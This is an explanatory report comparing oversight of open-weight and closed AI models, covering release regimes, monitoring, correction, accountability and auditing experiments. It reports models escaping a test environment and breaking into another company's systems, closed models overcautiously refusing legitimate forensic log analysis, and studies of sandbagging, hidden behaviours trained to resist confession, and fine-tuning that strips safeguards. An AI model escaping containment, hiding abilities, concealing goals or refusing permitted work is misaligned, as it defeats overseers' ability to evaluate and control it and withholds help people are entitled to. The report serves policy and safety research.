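# Who can oversee open-weight and closed AI models: regulatory capacity and release decisions

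## Release regimes, oversight tasks and the actors involved

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. A long training process sets these numbers, and a computer that holds the file can use them to answer requests. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy, study and alter the model, while everyone else depends on somebody else's computer for the answers. Much of the dispute about supervising AI models starts from this difference. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how people use the model and switch it off, but it permanently loses both powers if it publishes the weights.

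Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. People use it through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), but they never receive the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models. All four come from Chinese developers, and the UK government estimated in July 2026 that they were only months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. People often loosely call such models open source, although the developer usually keeps the training data and code private.

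Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to adapt it to legal drafting or to a language the developer neglected. It can also undo the effects of earlier training, including some safeguards, the measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards are filters around the model that screen requests and answers. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and run the model without the filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes leaving out the filters as trivial.

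### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing a model by openness, from giving outsiders no access to letting them rebuild it from scratch. Based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022, it distinguishes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit, but their risks are harder to control. Staged release differs from the other five levels because it is a schedule for moving along the scale rather than a fixed point on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) omits it from its own version of the scale and adds a level for hosted fine-tuning.

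Six release regimes are enough for discussing oversight. In a fully closed regime, only the developer's staff can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. A hosted service lets outsiders query the model through an app or API. The developer sees the traffic, can block accounts, and can change the model without telling anyone. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers submit training examples and use the resulting variant without receiving the weights. This reduces the developer's control, because fine-tuning can override a closed model's safety training even when the customer means no harm (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*).

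Access for vetted researchers gives a selected group more than the public gets, sometimes including the weights. The drawback is that the developer has to check the applicants and may well reject someone who would have found a fault. The fifth regime is downloadable weights, and the last adds the training data and code, so that outsiders can examine what the model learned from and, with enough computing power, train it again. Licences can restrict use under either of these two open regimes. BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 researchers built together, was released with its data and code but with restrictions on use.

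A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public, which is the argument for releasing in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied misuse between releases. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights last. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, so it is a developer's description of its own good practice. Staged release can also fail. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

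A published model may be too big for most people to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that a private copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000 without the servers to house them. Many users therefore rent computing power or use an open-weight model through a company that runs it for them, and such a company can monitor its customers much as a closed developer can. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that a closed developer loses the advantage of keeping the weights if it lets customers customise a model heavily without monitoring them or enforcing its terms.

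### Four tasks

Oversight is several jobs, and an actor who is good at one may be useless at another.

Inspecting a model means finding out what it can do and how it fails. Testers can do this superficially by sending it requests and reading the answers. With the weights, they can also examine the model's internal activity, or fine-tune it to override its safeguards and see how much dangerous ability they conceal. Inspectors need documents and interviews to learn what the weights don't show, such as how the developer filtered its training data or what its managers knew when they approved the release.

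Monitoring means observing how people use a released model and what harm follows. The developer of a closed model can log requests and look for patterns of abuse. These logs also contain customers' confidential material, which gives some organisations a reason to run an open-weight model on their own machines. Published weights cannot be monitored from a central point. Tse and colleagues suggest instead tracking abuse of comparable closed services, which gives some indication of how people use downloaded copies, and checking the modified versions that people post publicly. They concede that these measures do not fully make up for the lack of central monitoring.

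Correcting a model covers anything done after someone finds a fault. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort a developer's options into five kinds:

- blocking particular users or groups of users;
- limiting how often anyone can call on the model;
- restricting a capability or feature, for instance by filtering outputs;
- forbidding certain uses;
- shutting the model down.

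All five depend on control over access, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme and describe the restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for such models. A developer can also repair the model by retraining it, or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. An open-weight developer can also retrain its model, but it cannot make people install the new version.

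The last task is to establish who caused a harm and hold them responsible, whether in court, under a contract or by cutting off their access. With a closed model, there is at least an obvious party to approach first. An open-weight model may be modified several times in several countries before it causes harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should then be accountable. Making the original developer responsible for everything downstream would not easily solve this, since such duties are "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

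### Six actors

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) gives the fullest account of who is involved. It came from a workshop that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, held with the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2024. The paper traces an open model from chip suppliers and data providers to its end users, with evaluators at several points in this chain and journalists, unions and academics outside it. Six actors do most of the oversight.

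The developer trains the model and chooses the release regime. Governments make and enforce rules, and they test models through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). With a closed model, a government can act through the developer. Once the weights are released, it has to look for other chokepoints. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls still work, but only when applied at the right chokepoints.

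Independent auditors check developers' claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. They define four levels of assurance, and the higher the level, the less the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Developers have considerable influence over the timing and scope of any audit that uses confidential material, and over what the auditor may publish.

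Hosting platforms distribute weights or run models for others. They began as more or less neutral distributors but have had to moderate what they host. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and found that the platforms used licences, access restrictions and automated moderation, all with limited effect. Businesses that build on a model adapt it or put it into a product, and decide which filters to add and which updates to adopt. Public researchers are all those who study a model without special permission, including academics, security specialists, journalists and hobbyists.

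Closed release gives several of these roles to one company, which may be developer, host and app maker at once. Srikumar and colleagues say this simplifies accountability but also limits what outsiders can see and concentrates control.

### One fault under two regimes

Suppose a developer has trained a model to write software and answer security questions, but to refuse to help with attacks on the control systems of water plants. A meaningless string of characters at the start of a request stops the model from refusing. The same model could have this fault under two different release regimes. In the first, it runs only on the developer's servers. In the second, its weights have been on Hugging Face for three months, hundreds of people have published derivatives (altered versions of the model), and a cloud company runs the original for paying customers.

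The developer of a closed model is best placed to notice the fault, because the odd string will appear in its logs if anyone uses it, though someone has to be looking. Outsiders can also find the fault by chance when they send requests. With an open-weight model, far more people can search for the fault, and with better tools, because they can work on the weights directly. Some of them will be attackers, who have no reason to report what they find. Nobody else can see when the string is used on a private machine, but the cloud company might notice its own customers using it.

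A researcher who notices the fault still has to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed, and organisations that receive a report do not pass it on by default. One report to the developer may be enough for the closed model, unless rival models share the weakness. For the open-weight model, the researcher would have to write to the developer, the platform, the cloud company and all the makers of derivatives who have given contact details.

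The developer can confirm a reported fault in either an open-weight or a closed model. Outsiders find this harder with a closed model because the version they are testing may have changed recently. If a request that used to trigger the fault now fails, the developer may have repaired the weights or only added a filter that blocks the request. An auditor or a government tester with deeper access could tell which. With published weights, anyone who has the hardware can rerun the test on the identical file and get a firm answer, but only for the original model. Derivatives often inherit its faults, but someone has to test each one to know.

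Only the developer can repair the closed model. It can block the string within hours, suspend the accounts that used it and take longer to retrain the model. A business that builds on the model can only add a filter to its own product. If the developer is slow, or fears for its reputation or revenue, everyone else can do little except press it to act. Repairing the open-weight model does not depend on the developer alone. The developer, a university group or a competitor can publish a repaired version, the platform can take down the faulty file, and the cloud company can replace the copy it runs.

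A fix to the closed model reaches every user at their next request, including people who would rather keep the fault. With the open-weight model, it reaches only those who choose to install it and the customers of hosts that do. Removing the old version from the platform deters casual users, but a determined user will find another copy, and the person planning to attack a water plant already has the old file and will keep it.

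How well a fix for an open-weight model spreads depends largely on whom the fault hurts. If the model had instead been writing insecure code, the fault would harm its users, who would have good reason to install the update. The fix might then spread quite well, though slowly, much as software patches do. The gap between the open-weight and closed regimes is widest for faults that users want to keep.

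The reasoning so far suggests the hypothesis that publishing a model's weights lets more people inspect it but weakens the power to monitor and correct it for everyone except the hosts and businesses that run their own copies. The table states this hypothesis in a form that experiments, government tests and real cases can confirm or refute. Each cell rates closed models first and open-weight models second. "Strong" means that the actor can do the task without anyone's permission, "some" that it can do part of the task or needs cooperation, and "little" that it can do hardly more than an ordinary customer. The inspection ratings cover only the model itself, since the developer's internal records stay private under both regimes unless the developer agrees to show them or the law requires it to.

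| Actor | Inspect the model | Monitor its use | Correct it | Hold someone responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | strong / strong | strong / little | strong / some | some / little |
| Government | some / strong | some / little | some / little | strong / some |
| Independent auditor | some / strong | some / little | little / little | some / little |
| Hosting platform | no role / some | no role / some | no role / some | no role / some |
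| Business building on the model | little / strong | some / some | little / some | some / little |
| Public researchers | little / strong | little / little | little / little | little / some |

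## Arguments about who is best placed to oversee a model

Most people in the dispute over open weights agree on the basic facts. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July in defence of open weights, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. The letter was signed by 235 companies, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, replied within days that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The two camps disagree about which kind of oversight matters most and whom to trust with it. Supporters of closed release emphasise control over the running model. Defenders of open weights emphasise scrutiny by outsiders and, separately, independence from the companies that need overseeing.

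### Control over the running model

A model file on a disk harms nobody. Harm comes from particular requests and the answers to them, so anyone who hopes to prevent it has to see the requests and be able to step in. The argument from control builds on this in four steps:

1. Only the party that runs a model can see how people use it and refuse to serve them.
2. Under closed release that party is the developer, or a company under contract to it. Once the weights are public, it can be anyone.
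3. A developer that sees misuse will act on it.
4. A government can compel a developer that doesn't.

If all four claims are true, closed release gives developers the strongest oversight available, and gives it to governments at one remove.

The claims about who can see and refuse uses of a model are hard to dispute. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI could not recall those copies. A developer that publishes weights also loses smaller powers, such as watermarking. A closed service can put a hidden watermark in everything it produces, but Tse and colleagues point out that someone who runs a model privately can leave the watermark out or remove it through further training, which makes a fake harder to trace. Cloud hosts keep some of these powers, so the main distinction is between hosted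 and private copies.

The assumption that developers will act is much weaker. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. The company banned the account but did not tell the Canadian police, because the activity fell short of its threshold for a referral. Eight months later the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT, because the shooter had a second account, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. The referral threshold was a company policy rather than a technical limit, since by late February OpenAI was telling the Canadian government that its revised rules would have sent the messages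 to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*).

It is tempting to treat this case as a refutation of the whole argument, but it supports half of it. The detection worked. If the same person had used a downloaded model at home, no company would have had anything to report. What failed was the step from seeing to acting, and closed release does nothing to guarantee that step. (Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack, and a single case can't show how often developers do make the call.)

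Governments can also lack the power to oversee a model even when they know which company runs it. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and share them on the social network X. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, warned that "if X cannot control Grok, we will", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. The media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and publishers of pornography, and a chatbot that interacts with one person at a time can fall outside all of these. Malaysia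 and Indonesia suspended the service, which they could not have done to an image generator already on people's own computers.

A closed developer is a party that a government can regulate, but the government still needs a law that covers what the developer does. The argument from control would be much weaker if inquiries into serious harms repeatedly found that a closed developer had logged the warning signs and done nothing. It would also be weaker if police, banks and social networks caught people misusing private copies of models about as often as developers catch people misusing hosted ones.

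### Scrutiny by outsiders

Developers can be wrong about their own models, and they have commercial reasons to present them well. Anyone who has the weights can test a model without the developer's consent. The argument from scrutiny is that some of these people will actually do so and publish what they find, that somebody will then fix the problems, and that oversight will therefore no longer depend on the developer's consent.

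In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue that openness has three benefits for safety: independent scrutiny, repairs that many parties can make, and oversight from more than one culture. Their paper came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. As one example, they note that some standard measures of accuracy need the probabilities behind a model's answers, which the GPT-4 API did not supply, so outsiders could not calculate those measures. The OECD's *AI openness* (2025) also lists independent evaluation of risks, biases and vulnerabilities among the benefits of open weights. Researchers value this access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a big problem for research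 (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

Experiments can measure how much more a tester finds with the weights than without them. The weaker parts of the argument are the claims that enough people will look for problems and that their findings will lead to fixes. Both claims rely heavily on the history of open-source software.

### The comparison with open-source software

Open-source programmers have a saying that "many eyes make all bugs shallow", meaning that if enough people can read the code, someone will spot the mistake. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) think that at least the searching carries over to models with public weights. Anyone can attack an open-weight model to find its weaknesses, and the results can help other developers too.

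The ability to diagnose and repair faults carries over much less well from open-source software to open-weight models. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source code can usually find its cause by reading the code. With a model, the cause may lie in training data that the developer has kept private. Nobel and colleagues give the example of chatbots' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, though outsiders can't confirm this without the data.

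Open-source projects also let outsiders submit corrections, called pull requests, for the maintainers to merge. Intel and AMD regularly do this for Linux so that it works well on their chips. Nobody can do the same with a set of weights, because a contributor can't predict how a change will affect the rest of the model. Dissatisfied users also can't take a model in a new direction the way Apple did when it built an operating system on open-source code. They can fine-tune the model, but they would need the original training data to rebuild it. Someone who finds a deep flaw in an open-weight model may therefore have to ask the developer to fix it, much as a customer of a closed service would. These objections are weaker for the few models published with their data and code.

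Even in software, public inspection can miss serious flaws for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The code of both programs had been public all along. But because it was public, Anthropic could search it without anyone's permission, so openness also lets more capable reviewers find flaws that others have missed.

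Finding flaws has proved easier than checking and fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. That share will probably rise, since fixes take time. Some reports sent without an independent check may also be false alarms. But there are clearly too few people at every stage. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of nearly 38,000 suspected flaws, and Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace.

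The evidence on whether popular AI models attract more care is indirect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the model cards (the descriptions that developers publish alongside the weights) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About three quarters had something on safety, though often only a stock warning that the model might produce harmful content. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly the cards covered safety and related matters. Documentation is even thinner among less popular models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 Hugging Face models, of which under 10% had an entry for safety risks and 39% named their datasets. Both studies measure what developers write, not what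 outsiders test, so they can't show that nobody is testing the models. They do suggest that popularity alone doesn't lead developers to document their models more thoroughly.

Timing is another difficulty. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* criticizes DeepSeek and Alibaba for releasing capable open-weight models without safety evaluations comparable to a rival's, so that the public had to take the companies' word. This is a little unfair, because anyone with the hardware could download the models and run the missing tests, although by then it was too late to withhold the weights.

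Attackers can study the weights too. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei gives the example of a capable model that might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence against it would take years. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it sells closed models, but the doubt is reasonable, and the claim that more people inspecting a model will find more of its flaws doesn't resolve it.

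If the argument from scrutiny is right, outsiders should find serious faults sooner in widely used open-weight models than in comparable closed ones. The argument would also fail if testers with only API access found nearly everything that testers with the weights find. Faults that persisted for years in the copies people actually run would undermine oversight, even if outsiders had reported them promptly.

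### Independence from the company

Someone could accept all of these doubts about scrutiny and still object to closed release because it concentrates power. An overseer that gets its information from a company sees what the company chooses to show. Hrant Kostanyan complains in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) that closed developers design their own safety tests, grade them and publish the results, while most independent researchers can neither inspect the weights nor repeat the tests. A few companies, most of them in one or two countries, train the strongest closed models. If the only capable models were closed, those companies and their governments would decide what everyone else could know and do. People who object on these grounds conclude that some capable models should be controlled by people whom no company can overrule.

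On concentration, Kostanyan cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for roughly 88% of American businesses' use of language models through APIs. Microsoft warns in the July letter that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Both sources have commercial interests at stake. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, and many of the letter's signatories sell chips, computing power or hosting. Governments outside the United States and China have their own reasons to agree, and a 2026 OECD paper for the G7 links openness to less dependence on outside providers. But the paper excluded the risks of openness from its scope, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, so it can't be used to judge whether less dependence is worth those risks.

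Kostanyan describes an incident in July 2026 in which experimental OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards misclassified the forensic work as hacking. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. OpenAI had failed to contain its own models, and closed developers' restrictions then hindered the investigation. Closed developers can reduce this problem. In October Anthropic announced that it was expanding a programme that offers security professionals its models with fewer blocks, but they have to apply to the company and qualify.

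Open weights provide less independence than this argument suggests, because nobody can read a model's training data or its history of use from the weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, testing and users. Two open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30, below the average of about 40 for all 13. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. Closed developers mostly don't describe how people use their models, although they could, and open-weight developers are mostly unable to.

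Users of open weights also depend on the developer for the next version. Nobel and colleagues argue that Meta kept control over Llama's successors by withholding its training data. They compare this to Google's control over the web through Chromium, the open-source code on which several rival browsers run. The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so a European ministry that adopts one to avoid relying on American companies will usually rely on a Chinese developer instead. Unlike a customer of a closed service, the ministry can keep the model file whatever the developer or the Chinese government later decides.

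Laws can also make an overseer less dependent on the developer, without requiring the release of a model's weights. One version of a Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic endorsed, would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results, according to Axios. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Rules like these would take much of the decision about access away from the company. They would not help a country that has no jurisdiction over the developer, which is where the argument from independence is strongest.

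The claim that oversight of closed models depends on the company's goodwill would be false if auditors with a legal right of access regularly published findings that developers wanted to suppress. The argument would also be much weaker if most users of open weights rented them from the same few cloud companies that host the closed models.

### Responsibility when control is dispersed

All three arguments concern who can find or prevent a harm. Who should answer for a harm that nobody prevented is a separate question, and published weights make it harder to settle. Dries Buytaert, who created the open-source website software Drupal and supports open weights, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party answer for the choices it controlled. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A platform such as Hugging Face controls what it tells people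 about a file's origin and which security checks it runs. A company that builds a product controls what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what the system logs. Users answer for deliberate misuse.

Buytaert uses the open-source project Drupal as an example. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the project is not responsible just because the fraudster used its code. The project does control how it handles reports of security holes, so it keeps them private until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade. For regulation, he prefers a comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever controls the relevant decision. Blocking a model's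 release would be a rare last resort.

Applied crudely, the principle would reward developers for giving up control, since publishing the weights would also end their responsibility. Buytaert avoids this by holding developers responsible for the choice to release. That seems right, but it leaves open how much they should answer for. Suppose the attacker on the water plant used a modified version of the model. The developer published the weights, a stranger removed the refusals, the platform hosted the result, and the attacker chose the target, so each can argue that someone else had more control.

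The comparison with cars also fails for users. A car has a number plate, and the police can stop it and take away the driver's licence. Nothing equivalent exists for a model on a private machine, so the person most to blame may be the hardest to find. The remaining parties to hold responsible are the developer, the platform and any company that built a product on the model, all of which had less control over how it was used.

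Contracts do little to fill the gap in oversight. In the sample that Chae and colleagues studied, only 21% of models came with an acceptable use policy. About 61% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. These grant such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with them and may be unenforceable. American courts are also sceptical of terms that users see only as a link. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up almost a fifth of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. A developer with an enforceable contract would also have to find out that a user had breached it.

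The Tumbler Ridge shooting is a simpler case. Turki reports that the family of a girl whom the shooter seriously injured has sued OpenAI for negligence. Under Buytaert's principle, OpenAI is responsible for its referral threshold and for how it enforced the ban, because it alone controlled both.

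## Experiments on what auditors can find with and without the weights

Since 2025, several teams have tested the argument from scrutiny by hiding something in a model and giving auditors different tools to look for it. Access to the weights helped a great deal with some questions and surprisingly little with others.

### Levels of access

The usual terms for audit access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which took three from software testing and added a fourth. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. With white-box access, an auditor has the whole model and can read its internal activity or fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers material other than the model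 itself, including training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

The table divides access slightly more finely, because fine-tuning is possible without holding the weights.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | Who has it for a closed model | Who has it for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | That an ability or fault exists, if some request brings it out | Any customer, with the developer's filters in place | Anyone |
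| Internal states | How likely an answer was, and sometimes what the model has registered but not written | A few outsiders, by agreement | Anyone with the hardware |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that safety training hid without removing | Customers of some hosted services, on the developer's terms | Anyone with the hardware |
| Full weights | All of the above, on a fixed copy that others can retest | Hardly anyone outside the developer | Anyone with the hardware |
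| Documents and staff | Where a fault came from and what the developer knew about it | Auditors whom the developer or the law lets in | The same |

When Casper, Kolt and their co-authors wrote, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than ask questions and read the answers. They argued that these "black-box" audits were not enough. A model accepts far more requests than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a fault with an odd trigger, like the meaningless string in the water-plant example. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper drew on other people's research and included no comparison of its own, so it could not measure how much black-box audits miss.

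*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box access and calls it the minimum for any informative audit. Such access is less risky for the developer, and the results show how the system behaves in practice. The second advantage matters because customers use a model together with its filters and instructions, which an auditor who studies only the weights does not see.

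*The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sampled published studies and found that those using closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. Most of the studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights.

### Knowledge that questions did not bring out

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much black-box tests can miss. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject while preserving the rest. The subject was biology that could be used in weapons. The team saved each method's model at eight points during training, which gave 64 models, and added one published by other researchers.

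They then tried to recover the lost knowledge in 11 ways. Five only reworded the request. The other six altered the model, for instance by disturbing its internal activity, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After unlearning, the best model from each of the eight methods scored between 24% and 32%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The most effective change of wording raised these scores only to between 27% and 39%. Altering the models themselves raised seven of the eight scores to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but unlearning had damaged that model so badly that it often struggled to write fluently. An auditor who could only question the models would have concluded that most of the dangerous knowledge was gone, although seven of the eight models retained most of it.

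On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best rewording. AISI also contributed its own rewording attack, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The team ran a similar experiment on nine ready-made models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat rewording.

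If a closed developer doesn't offer fine-tuning, its customers can't recover knowledge this way, so the fine-tuned score overstates what they could get out of the model. For an open-weight model the score is realistic, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune it. Che and colleagues think the score is useful even for closed models, much as engineers test a building under more weight than it will carry. Adding results from altered models to a forecast of the worst rewording attack improved the forecast a little, raising its correlation with the outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

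The main limitation is that all the models were derived from one with only 8 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently. Multiple-choice answers are also a poor guide to whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

### Behaviour that nobody had described

Che's team knew what they were looking for, but auditors often don't, and in those cases the weights have helped less. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model. Some were easy to spot, such as flattery, while others appeared only in certain contexts, such as a secret loyalty in geopolitics. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked. An AI investigator examined each of the 56 resulting models 16 times with every set of tools. A run counted as a success if one of the investigator's ten final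 guesses was right.

With only an ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse than the best tool. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on harder ones they made little difference or lowered it. One tool meant to push the model towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

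This result is weaker evidence against auditors needing the weights than it first appears, because the three best tools all required control over the exact text that reached the model. They made the model continue plain text outside any conversation, write the user's side of one, or begin its reply with words the investigator had chosen. People who run their own copy can always do this, but customers in a chat app can't, and a closed developer may or may not allow it through its API. So "black-box" access in this experiment was more than most outsiders get from a closed service. Another limitation is that the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, which often failed to use good evidence from the tools. None of the tools involved fine-tuning.

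*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include fine-tuning. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test, which could lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards. Researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the experiment, in which one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the request contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

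In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 hours questioning the models and reading their internal activity. They classified only one of the five correctly: they missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. They then had another 80 hours, when they could also train the models, and classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance. Readings of internal activity had pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they had also produced false alarms, and the auditors didn't know when to trust them.

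The training was more useful than this score suggests. A single correct worked example from the relevant test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An auditor who can fine-tune may therefore learn what a model can do, which is usually what matters for a release decision, without learning whether the model had been concealing it.

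Taylor and colleagues tested too few models to show how often auditors would succeed in general. They also trained the concealment in directly, and a model that learned to sandbag some other way might be easier or harder to catch. Still, their result fits with Che's. Fine-tuning has been the most clearly useful form of deep access, while reading a model's internals is promising but unreliable. The developer of a closed model could let auditors fine-tune it without handing over the weights.

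### Tests suited to open weights

If downloaders can fine-tune a model, the developer should find out before release what happens when they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires this. But Che and colleagues note that the tests Meta reported running before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not involve altering the models.

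Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that the usual evaluations suit closed models and overlook risks specific to open weights. They propose four practices to address those risks, and checked whether developers had followed them for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers followed all four practices for one family and none of them for most families. In most cases, then, the developer released the models without doing the tests that would show whether they were dangerous.

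In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous tasks, including hacking exercises. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" threshold for biological and cyber risk. It might have slightly extended what was possible in biology with other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would do limited additional harm.

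A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to stop early when it attacks its own model, and better methods may appear after publication. But outsiders can repeat the test on the published weights, which they can't do with a closed model. Casper and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on open-weight risks, count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Nobody can audit every derivative, especially those that don't exist yet, but testing a deliberately bad version gives some idea of how bad they could be.

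Results from ordinary prompting need a caveat when the model is open-weight. CAISI included one in its assessment of GLM-5.2, noting that it had measured resistance to prompt-based attacks but that people who host the model themselves can still bypass its safeguards.

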